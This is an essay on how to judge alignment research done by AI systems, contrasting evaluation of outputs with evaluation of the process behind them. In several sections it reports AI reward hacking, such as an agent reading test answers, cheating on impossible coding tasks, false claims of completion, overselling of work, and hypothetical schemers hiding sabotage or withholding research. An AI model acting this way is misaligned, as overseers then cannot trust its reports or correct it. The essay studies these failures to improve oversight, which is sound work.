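# Judging automated alignment research by its output and by the process that produced it

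## Why automated alignment research is hard to check

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. It includes training methods, tests for dishonest or dangerous behaviour, tools for looking inside a model, and arguments about what could go wrong with systems that nobody has built yet. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and the people who receive the results have to decide how much to trust them.

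Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave language models further training (fine-tuning) on computer code with security holes, and the models became misaligned in ways that went well beyond code. A sceptic can repeat this experiment, change the data or try another model. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues analysed a risk called learned optimisation. A training process that selects for good results may produce a system with its own goal, and that goal may match the intended one during training but differ from it later. Nobody in 2019 had a system on which to test the central claim, so readers could only follow the argument and judge whether each step held.

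### How much of the work AI systems do

The usual reason for automating alignment research is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that learning to build very capable AI safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce while AI labour is speeding up the development of more capable AI. There is some evidence for this speed-up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. In summarising METR's findings, one of Anthropic's co-founders added that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

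OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on research tasks. Its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to the news site Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

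Those figures cover AI research in general. In 2026, Anthropic ran experiments in which Claude agents proposed, ran and analysed their own alignment studies, on problems that came with a numerical score. Where no such score exists, people still seem to do more of the thinking. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two recent flagship models.

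### What evaluation is for, and how it fails

Automating any kind of work requires a way to tell good work from bad. The most direct use of that judgement is in training. The AI produces many pieces of work, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring work more likely. Quality affects this process only through the score, so if graders prefer confident prose to correct analysis, the model gets better at writing confident prose. Carlsmith points out that evaluation matters even to a team that never trains on it, because the team still works by trial and error. It tries different prompts, tools and ways of dividing the work among agents, and keeps whatever seems to help, which it can't do without some way to tell whether the research got better.

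Carlsmith lists three ways in which evaluation can fail here, without claiming that the list is complete.

*Sycophancy*, in his sense, is the production of content that plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluator. Suppose that a lab's staff already believe that a certain training method makes models honest. An AI that writes up an ambiguous experiment as support for the method will get good marks from them, and the write-up need not contain a single false number. (Some researchers use the word more narrowly. For Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), it means caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.)

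In *reward hacking*, an AI cheats by getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which the task was to train a model to predict whether pieces of code were correct. One of the research agents found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answers. The resulting score was no evidence about the training method under study, and Anthropic disqualified the entry. Carlsmith admits that the distinction between reward hacking and sycophancy is blurry. His rule of thumb is that sycophancy works through the content of the output and reward hacking through some other channel.

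*Cluelessness* is the condition of an evaluator who can't tell what to think of an output. For example, an AI might produce forty pages of new mathematics about what an agent is, using definitions that no reviewer has seen before. The reviewers may find no mistakes and still have no idea whether the work is a breakthrough or worthless. This differs from sycophancy, where the evaluator wrongly approves the output. Cluelessness is probably the least dangerous of Carlsmith's three failures, because people who know they can't judge a result can decline to rely on it, though a team in a hurry may rely on it anyway.

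All of this can happen without *scheming*, in which an AI works against its developers over the long run. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so an isolated act of reward hacking doesn't qualify. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two employees. One cuts corners to get a good performance review. The other wants the company to fail, and will do careful, honest-looking work for months if that protects the one act of sabotage that matters. If a test gives more reward for openly taking a shortcut, an AI that only wants reward will take the shortcut and reveal itself, while a schemer has a reason to forgo the reward and stay hidden. A schemer may also withhold good research that it could have done,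 and checking the delivered work won't directly reveal this.

Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely in 2025 that the models of the day were schemers, but more ordinary failures are well documented. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues collect figures from the developers' own reports of April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Both developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the impossible tasks are still informative because they show how models behave when honest work can't earn a good mark.

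### Three kinds of research, by how people judge them

How badly these failures bite depends on what evaluators have to go on. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on exactly this basis.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where the evaluator checks whether a clear quantitative measure improved. The standard example from capabilities research (work on making AI systems more able) is a model's error in predicting internet text. Alignment has numbers too, such as how often a model reward-hacks or the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed against it.

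Carlsmith's next category is normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics. Here evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether the experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts that nobody has checked yet. People have a good record of answering such questions, which Carlsmith credits to steady testing of ideas by experiment and to formal methods, such as proofs, which mathematicians are good at checking. Fields with less of either do worse, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. Much alignment research belongs in this category, including the insecure-code study, and Carlsmith calls it *empirical alignment research*. It has some advantages over biology, because researchers can examine and alter a model freely and experiments run at the speed of computers.

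*Conceptual research* has to be judged without either aid. People think about the work, argue about it and come to a view, but no later result shows whether they were right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks humans have a fairly weak record in them, given how long the disagreements last. In alignment, conceptual research includes the analysis of threats from future systems, overall strategies, and much of the reasoning in a *safety case*, the structured argument that a given system is safe enough to use.

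Carlsmith uses "conceptual" to describe how research is judged, not the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it by its mathematics and its experimental predictions. A piece of research can therefore change category. For example, as AI systems have grown more capable, researchers have become able to test hypotheses from earlier, purely theoretical discussions of deceptive AI.

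Carlsmith also argues that automating conceptual research only requires evaluators to recognise work as good as that of the best human experts, even if they don't know the true answers. Philosophers, for instance, often agree that an argument is strong while disagreeing about its conclusion. He finds this only mildly reassuring, since philosophers often disagree about quality as well.

The three kinds of work depend on one another more than the sorting suggests. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes benchmark design as conceptual work, although in practice it is tied to experimental work and is often the hardest part of it. That seems right, and it matters especially for the easy category. Researchers can clearly measure a falling rate of deception on a test, but they have to judge whether the test captures the deception that people worry about. Anthropic's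 *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges much the same point, calling it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research even where benchmarks can count common failures.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place individual tasks within a research project on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's findings imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

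A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exact rules for spotting a bus in a photograph, yet people do it almost perfectly, so they can supervise an AI that does it. The problem is *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues define as tasks without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, but when they share a bias, more reviewers give the same wrong answer with more confidence, and an AI that learns from their verdicts learns the bias too.

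Experts' judgements of research ideas are noisy. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals for safety experiments. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53% of the time, close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% on judgements they felt strongly confident about. On a final set of clearer cases, Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77%; the best AI model reached 60%, and most of the others did about as well as chance. Disagreement shows noise but doesn't by itself prove a shared bias. These proposals were for empirical work, so even where an experiment can settle the result, the choice of which experiment to run may depend on judgements that experts struggle to agree on.

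### What a wrong verdict costs

A field can survive weak judgement if it has time to correct its mistakes, as physics did. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's paper of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show that science progresses more through repeated correction than through sound individual judgement.

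Capabilities researchers can usually recover from a mistake. Carlsmith observes that if sycophancy or reward hacking spoils a training run, the developers lose time and money, then try again. But if the same failure puts a critical flaw into the safety case for a very capable system, the developers deploy the system because they believe it is safe, and they may learn of the mistake only through the catastrophe that the safety case was meant to rule out.

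In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes the problem as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but a failure can kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. The trade-off is milder for an AI meant to make money, because a company can deploy it, measure the profits and absorb a few expensive failures. The equivalent direct test in alignment would be to release a superintelligent system that might be misaligned. Because that is too dangerous, researchers have to rely on proxies, and Griffin thinks it may be unwise to optimise for one of these, "looks like good alignment research to human evaluators". He leaves open whether any alignment tasks have feedback that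 is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, and much of the disagreement about automating the field depends on the answer.

The asymmetry applies only to systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Errors about weaker systems are mostly recoverable, so researchers can still learn from them. People can also have evidence about how a system will behave without testing it directly. Carlsmith gives the example of a man called Bob. Someone who knows Bob well can be quite sure, before ever handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab anyone with it. That confidence comes from knowing Bob, and an evaluator of alignment research can likewise consider the AI that did the work as well as the work itself.

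## What separates output-focused from process-focused evaluation

Carlsmith considers a process P that produces an output O, and an evaluator who wants to know whether O has a property X. The evaluation is *output-focused* to the extent that it concentrates on O, and *process-focused* to the extent that it concentrates on P.

His example is a textbook written by professors on string theory, a highly mathematical branch of theoretical physics. A reader wants to know whether the book is broadly accurate and up to date. An output-focused reader works through it and tries to understand its claims. A process-focused reader asks about the professors' reputations and the book's peer review. Most buyers couldn't check the equations, so if they trust the book, it is because of who wrote it and who reviewed it.

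In automated alignment research, the output might be a report that a new training method makes models less deceptive. The process then covers the AI that wrote the report, the training that shaped that AI, and its work on the project. It also matters what evaluators want to know about the output. Repeating the experiment may settle whether the report's main claim is true, but not whether the report is the best work the AI could have done.

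### A test for the difference

The phrase "to the extent that it concentrates on" doesn't settle every case. Carlsmith suggests a sharper criterion in a footnote, where he describes a pure case of output-focused evaluation as one that holds with equal force whatever process produced the output. By this test, an evaluation is output-focused to the extent that its verdict would still stand if a different producer had made the same output and the evaluator had found the same things by examining it.

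Here, "stand" means "remain justified." Who wrote an equation in the textbook doesn't affect whether it is right, but it can affect how much a reader's spot check proves. Let X be the claim that the output has the property in question, *e* what the evaluator finds on examining the output, and P the process that produced it. The evaluation is purely output-focused if Pr(X | *e*, P) is the same for every P. If this probability varies widely with P, the verdict rests mostly on the process. Someone who trusts the textbook only because of the professors' reputation hasn't examined the output, so they have no *e*.

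Checking prime factors is about as close as evaluation gets to being purely output-focused. Suppose someone knows that 8,633 is the product of exactly two primes. Finding them takes some searching, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication: 89 × 97 = 8,633. That multiplication is equally strong proof whether the proposal came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a hostile superintelligence. Carlsmith limits the claim to numbers of reasonable size, which a person can multiply correctly. Even this check involves an assumption about the producer, because the person needs a calculator that the producer hasn't tampered with.

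Evaluation of a solar cell is harder to classify. An engineer can put the cell under a lamp, measure the current and compare the result with the specification, all without examining anything but the cell. Carlsmith asks whether the engineer can be confident that an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence couldn't build a cell that passes these tests and still doesn't work as intended, for instance because it contains a part that makes it fail after a year on a roof. If the engineer can't rule this out, trusting the tests depends on the premise that an ordinary human company made the cell. The evaluation is then partly process-focused, even if the engineer never thought about the company.

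### Why pure cases are rare

Multiplication works so well as a check because it tests the whole of the property in question. If the product is right, nothing else about the two numbers could be wrong. Most tests cover only a sample of what matters, such as a few hours under a lamp for a solar cell that should last for decades. Engineers rely on experience to infer the rest, since cells from ordinary manufacturers that do well in the laboratory mostly do well on the roof. But that pattern was observed in cells from one kind of maker and may not hold for cells from a very different kind.

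Similarly, a physicist who reads the string theory textbook will probably check only a few equations and assume the rest are about as good, because professors don't normally get some chapters right and plant errors in others.

This kind of inference can fail even when the maker has no bad intentions. If developers train an AI by rewarding it for passing a fixed set of tests, a pass from that AI is weaker evidence than the same pass from an AI that never trained on them. The evaluator has to know something about the training to judge how much weaker it is.

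The standard "whatever had produced the output" is very demanding, since it includes producers of unlimited skill and malice. An evaluator rarely needs to meet it in full. Carlsmith points out that the automated researchers he has in mind only need to match top human experts, and that they won't necessarily be schemers. If an evaluator has good reason to rule out a superhuman saboteur, the checks only need to work for the remaining possible producers, but that reason is itself process-focused evidence. Scientists who review one another's papers already have a lot of evidence of this kind, because they usually have good grounds to think a colleague is mostly trying to do good research. Carlsmith thinks similar grounds may be harder to find with AIs, in which case evaluators have to examine the output more rigorously.

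### Code, logs and written reasoning

Besides a report, an AI that carries out a research project leaves behind code, logs of experimental runs, and often a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. These all look like evidence about the process, but the AI wrote much of this material, so it is also output. We can still use the test to classify this material if we apply it to how the evaluator uses the material rather than to the material itself.

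Suppose an agent reports that its method cut a model's rate of reward hacking from 20% to 5%. A reviewer might read the code, confirm that it measures the right thing, run it again and get 5%. This check is output-focused, because her finding would count for nearly as much if somebody else had written the code. She might instead learn from the logs that the agent tried forty variants of the method and reported only the best one, which gives her reason to suspect that luck played a part. That evidence is process-focused because it concerns how the agent arrived at its number.

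How far an evaluator can rely on the logs depends on who kept them. If the laboratory's software recorded every run automatically and the agent couldn't alter the record, the agent's honesty hardly matters. If the agent wrote the log, the log is good evidence of what happened only if the agent reports honestly, and the evaluator can't establish that by reading the log more carefully.

A reviewer can use a chain of thought in two ways. She can read it as an argument and check whether each step follows from the last, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Or she can read it as a record of what led the model to its conclusion, in which case its value depends on how well the words match the computation inside the model. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, warn that the two may not match, because most of the reasoning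 happens in the neural network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). They add that this caution matters most where a model might deceive.

### Three things that "process" can mean

The professors' education, their reliability as physicists and the care they took over this textbook are all facts about the process that produced it. An evaluator who knows one of these facts may still be badly informed about the others.

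For an AI, *how the researcher was made* covers its training data and whatever its developers rewarded. Carlsmith counts the process of creating an AI as part of P. An evaluator who learns that developers trained a model to win human reviewers' approval has reason to discount the persuasiveness of its reports before reading any of them.

*What the researcher is disposed to do* means how it behaves across many tasks, including those where nobody can check its work. Carlsmith mostly has this in mind when he discusses process-focused methods. He treats the whole problem as one of generalization, in which an evaluator starts from how an AI behaves where people can judge its output well and tries to predict how it will behave where they can't. The evidence may come from the AI's behaviour or its internal workings.

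*How the researcher did this piece of work* is about a single project: which experiments the researcher ran, what it threw away, and whether its tools worked properly.

Training shapes dispositions and dispositions shape conduct, but only loosely. In the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, someone who knew that the model had been further trained on flawed code could easily have failed to predict that it would misbehave in matters unrelated to code. A well-trained, reliable scientist can still misread an instrument, and neither her degree nor her record will reveal the mistake. Someone who asks for "process evidence" about a piece of research should therefore say whether they want evidence about training, dispositions or conduct.

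Peer review complicates the distinction because it can support either kind of evaluation. A referee who checks the textbook's derivations is doing output-focused evaluation. A buyer who knows only that referees approved the book is doing process-focused evaluation, because the buyer is relying on a fact about how the book came to be published. More generally, when one person examines an output, someone who learns only that the examination took place often has evidence about the process instead.

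### Process supervision is a different distinction

The distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation is easily confused with an older one in machine learning. *Outcome supervision* trains a model with feedback on its final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step towards it. Both supply a training signal, and process supervision is still largely output-focused in Carlsmith's sense.

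Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school mathematics problems. Models that learned only from correct final answers and models that learned from full worked solutions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the solution-trained model. Both figures are very noisy because the annotators often disagreed. In one example, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly calculated that a man who changes his mask six times a day uses twelve masks in two days.

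About six months later, a team at OpenAI tried harder problems and used far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 such labels. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores solutions, and had it pick the best of many attempts at each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. These results come from models of 2022 and 2023.

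The "process" in process supervision is the working on the page, which is part of O. In one problem that the labellers saw, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model called the numerator *x* and wrote *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and finally *x* = 14. A labeller who marks the third equation as correct has checked that 2(3*x* − 7) equals 6*x* − 14. That judgement would be just as correct if a schoolchild or a scheming model had written the line. Checking a final answer against an answer key examines a smaller part of O.

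Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the words more broadly. It is part of an essay that both of these papers cite as *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation that wanted AI to help people reason. In its terms, process-based systems follow a breakdown of the task that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, while outcome-based systems learn end to end by trying to improve the final result. One can judge something by how well it works in practice or, failing that, by whether it is "structurally the right thing to do". For example, engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought argued for this kind of judgement because many important tasks, including alignment research, don't provide outcomes in time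 to learn from them, and because capable systems may learn to game any outcome measure people use.

A business plan is an *output* that someone can read before its *outcome*, the profit, is known. Ought describes an AI adviser that learns to suggest decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped human supervisor, and classes it as process-based because nobody waits for the profits. In Carlsmith's terms, though, a supervisor who judges the plan's merits by reading it closely is doing output-focused evaluation.

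The two distinctions sometimes overlap. If engineers build a system from separate modules that each have a known job and pass a written result to the next, the intermediate text shows at least part of how the system got its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps may not match the real reasoning, but they make an exception for strictly modular systems. Developers' use of process supervision on a model is also evidence about how they made it, and a later evaluator can consider that evidence when judging the model's research.

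### What a novice has to go on

Long before AIs did research, philosophers asked how to judge a claim that one can't check. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to settle the matter. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help, most of which are process-focused.

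- The experts' arguments can serve in both ways. A novice who understands the premises and sees that they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls *direct* justification, which is output-focused. More often the novice can't follow the technical points but notices that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none. The novice then infers that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this justification *indirect*, and it is process-focused because it goes through a judgement about the speaker.
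- Agreement from other experts is output-focused at second hand, provided that they examined the claim for themselves. Their support would then count whoever had made the claim first, though the novice still needs some reason to trust them.
- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including the appraisals behind degrees and professional accreditation, are process-focused. They concern the experts' training and competence.
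- Evidence of interests and biases is process-focused too. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
- A track record is process-focused evidence about the present claim, although somebody has to build it up from output-focused checks of earlier ones.

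Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when the experts aren't independent. Goldman shows this with a little probability. Suppose that expert A already believes a hypothesis H, and the novice learns that expert B believes it too. B's agreement adds support only if

Pr(B believes H | A believes H, and H is true) > Pr(B believes H | A believes H, and H is false).

A guru's devoted follower fails this condition because he believes whatever the guru believes, true or false. A less devoted follower who copies only 80% of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if he copies the false ones as readily as the true ones. So a novice can't judge a claim just by counting how many people believe it. The same condition applies when several copies of one AI model all approve a piece of research, since a mistake that one copy misses may well be missed by the rest.

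Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims because a claim can be beyond their ability to judge at one time and within it at another. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. If someone keeps making predictions like this and keeps being right, a novice can recognise, without learning any astronomy, that the person must know something.

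Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", partly because novices often can't get the records they need. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. For conceptual alignment research, such a record may not exist, because an argument about what a future system would do might not be checkable until after people have had to act on it.

Today's alignment researchers can follow much of what an AI gives them, so they aren't novices in Goldman's sense. They are more like scientists who assess their peers by comparing the peers' views with their own. If AI research moved beyond what they could follow, they would be more like novices and would depend more on process-focused evidence.

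### Is this the genetic fallacy?

A critic could say that process-focused evaluation commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Whether a training method reduces deception doesn't depend on which AI ran the study, so on this view an evaluator should judge the study and ignore the AI.

The reply is that a claim's origin can be evidence about it without being proof of it. Goldman imagines a passer-by stating a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the hearer understands but has never thought about. The hearer has much better reason to believe it if the speaker is a mathematics professor than if the speaker is nine years old, since a professor is in a position to know such things. In another of his examples, someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes and listens to a person nearby describe the passing cars. Believing the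 descriptions seems reasonable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and isn't facing the road. This discovery removes the reason for believing the speaker, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

The critic is right about cases like the prime factors. Once someone has multiplied the two numbers, it doesn't matter that an untrustworthy AI proposed them. The same is true of a proof that a reviewer has checked completely. But few pieces of alignment research can be checked that thoroughly. For the rest, it is not a fallacy to ask whether the AI behind a result was in a position to know it and whether it had any reason to misreport it.

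## Judging the research itself, with and without AI help

The simplest way to judge an AI's research is to have experts read it as they would read a colleague's. There is a short argument that this should be enough, which Carlsmith sets out before questioning it:

1. If human researchers could solve the alignment problem by themselves, they must be able to recognise sound alignment research when other humans produce it.
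2. Automated alignment research only has to be as good as the best human research.
3. So if human review works well enough for human research, it should work well enough for automated research too.

The first premise won't persuade anyone who doubts that humans could solve the problem alone. Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) makes a similar argument without that assumption. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it, and every AI developer would have to find it separately. Weak evaluation would therefore be a problem even if humans did all the research.

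One reader in the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, thinks people are more likely to adopt bad proposals than to overlook good ones, because informal arguments with hidden flaws convince them too easily. The reader cites the history of philosophy and of cryptography, where experts have trusted many arguments and codes that later failed. Adopting bad proposals seems the more serious worry, because approving a flawed safety case does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

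Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith says this raises the question of whose judgement defines "top human" work. Baig and colleagues found that the disagreement can be large even on empirical topics. This doesn't refute the first premise, since one group of experts may be right and may be able to recognise a solution. But a lab that has to act on a verdict needs a way to tell which group is right.

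### Is checking easier than producing?

The argument for human review is closely related to the more general idea that judging work is easier than producing it. If this holds for alignment research, people can leave the research to AIs and spend their own time evaluating it. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote the post, gives everyday examples. Almost anyone can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. A football crowd can tell which side is winning, though few people in it could play at that level. He also describes the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a product contains what its label promises, and low-quality products are common.

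His closest comparison is with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When the organisers had two committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of the accept-or-reject decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the conference's experiments, because a rerun of the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

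Both descriptions can be true. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100, and about half of these are the same papers. The committees then disagree about 23 papers and agree about the other 77. But most of this agreement is on papers that both reject, and two committees that chose their 23 papers at random would still agree about 65 of the 100. So reviewers do detect quality, but less reliably than the 77% suggests.

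For some tasks, though, producing an answer is clearly easier than judging one. Anyone can write a computer program that halts, or eventually finishes, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Leike lists other exceptions, such as encryption. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very difficult to tell whether some block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

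A reviewer who asks for a program that halts and receives an incomprehensible one can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Evaluators of research can likewise refuse any result that isn't in a form they can check. This works when the question has some answer that is easy to check, but it isn't clear that every important question in alignment has one. For example, a developer may need to know whether a particular system would deceive people in a situation that has never occurred. The developer can't replace that system with a simpler one whose honesty is obvious unless the simpler one is also good enough to use.

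Some claims are also much harder to confirm than others. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but to confirm that it has no holes, a reviewer has to consider every way an attacker might try. Most claims about safety are of the second kind.

In the 2022 post, Leike treats his examples as strong hints about alignment research, but not as proof. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims outright that checking is easier for academic research, including alignment research. He is more careful in the discussion of his other post, where he separates two claims. The strong claim, which he thinks is probably false, is that people can avoid accepting any bad proposals. (Rejecting some good ones matters less, since an AI can produce more.) The weaker claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them. He is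 generally optimistic that this will be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

The second premise concerns how good the automated work is. Even if it is as good as the best human work, its faults may be harder to find. Carlsmith's main reply to the argument is that reviewers usually know a colleague is trying to do good work, but may not know this about an AI. He gives the example of an employer checking an employee's code. The check may be thorough enough to catch innocent bugs but not one the employee deliberately hid. It can still be adequate if the employer has separate evidence that the employee isn't hiding bugs.

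Leike describes a trick that such a check could easily miss. A programmer who controls only the random numbers used in training can give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later. A reviewer who hasn't heard of this trick could read the training code and overlook the flaw. She could normally run suspicious code to see what it does, but that is unsafe if the code might be an attempt to break out of its test environment. In that case, Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw.

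An AI doesn't have to be hostile to produce alignment proposals that look good but don't work. A commenter on Leike's post illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that, of all texts 10,000 bits long, 2<sup>200</sup> are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2<sup>100</sup> are proposals that would work. An AI that has learned only to look promising might produce any of the 2<sup>200</sup>, so the chance that its proposal works is one in 2<sup>100</sup>. Longer review would help by reducing the number of bad proposals that still look good. Another comment offers a guess that 2<sup>150</sup> would survive five years of study by a top researcher. Even then, only one in 2<sup>50</sup> of the survivors would work, or about one in a quadrillion.

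An obvious problem is that this argument seems to apply to human authors as well. Most of the persuasive texts a person could write about alignment are wrong, yet people sometimes write correct ones because they try to work out what is true rather than choosing at random among persuasive texts. The defender of the argument replies that a human author knows how she arrived at her proposal and can trust that process as well as the result. So we can't use the share of persuasive texts that are wrong to judge an AI's proposal without some view of what the AI was trying to do when it wrote it. Carlsmith makes much the same point.

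Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to spot than a human researcher's, even when they assume that the AI has no hidden aim. One reason is *optimisation pressure*. Training on human feedback discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time, so that they catch half of all errors. If training then removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. The AI now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them.

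AIs may also make *alien mistakes*, which don't resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience with people is a poor guide to finding them. For example, an AI that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. This mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so the model under test could recognise an AI-written test from features that no reviewer would think to check.

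A solution for very advanced AI may also rest on arguments that people can't follow. The arguments might use concepts that no human has, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. Finally, if AIs produce much more research than people do, there will be more errors in total, and reviewers will be under pressure to read quickly.

These reasons don't all apply equally. Optimisation pressure comes from training on reviewers' approval, and a commenter on Leike's post points out that an AI trained only to imitate existing alignment research wouldn't be under the same pressure. Arguments that people can't follow are mainly a problem with systems more capable than today's. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

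### What happens when experts review AI research

Kirgis and colleagues devised a test, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, in which the reviewers already know the research question extremely well. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but hadn't made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

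They did this with two papers. One, by researchers at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access.

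The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run real experiments, and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, gave up on them when the first results were poor, and wrote papers about the negative results. In the study of changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same faults when they repeated that study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

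The reviewers did find a few minor results relevant. In the persona study, the agent trained a model on the style of misaligned answers without their harmful content, and this narrow training didn't lead to broad misbehaviour. That is a potentially useful addition to the insecure-code experiment, in which narrow training did lead to broad misbehaviour.

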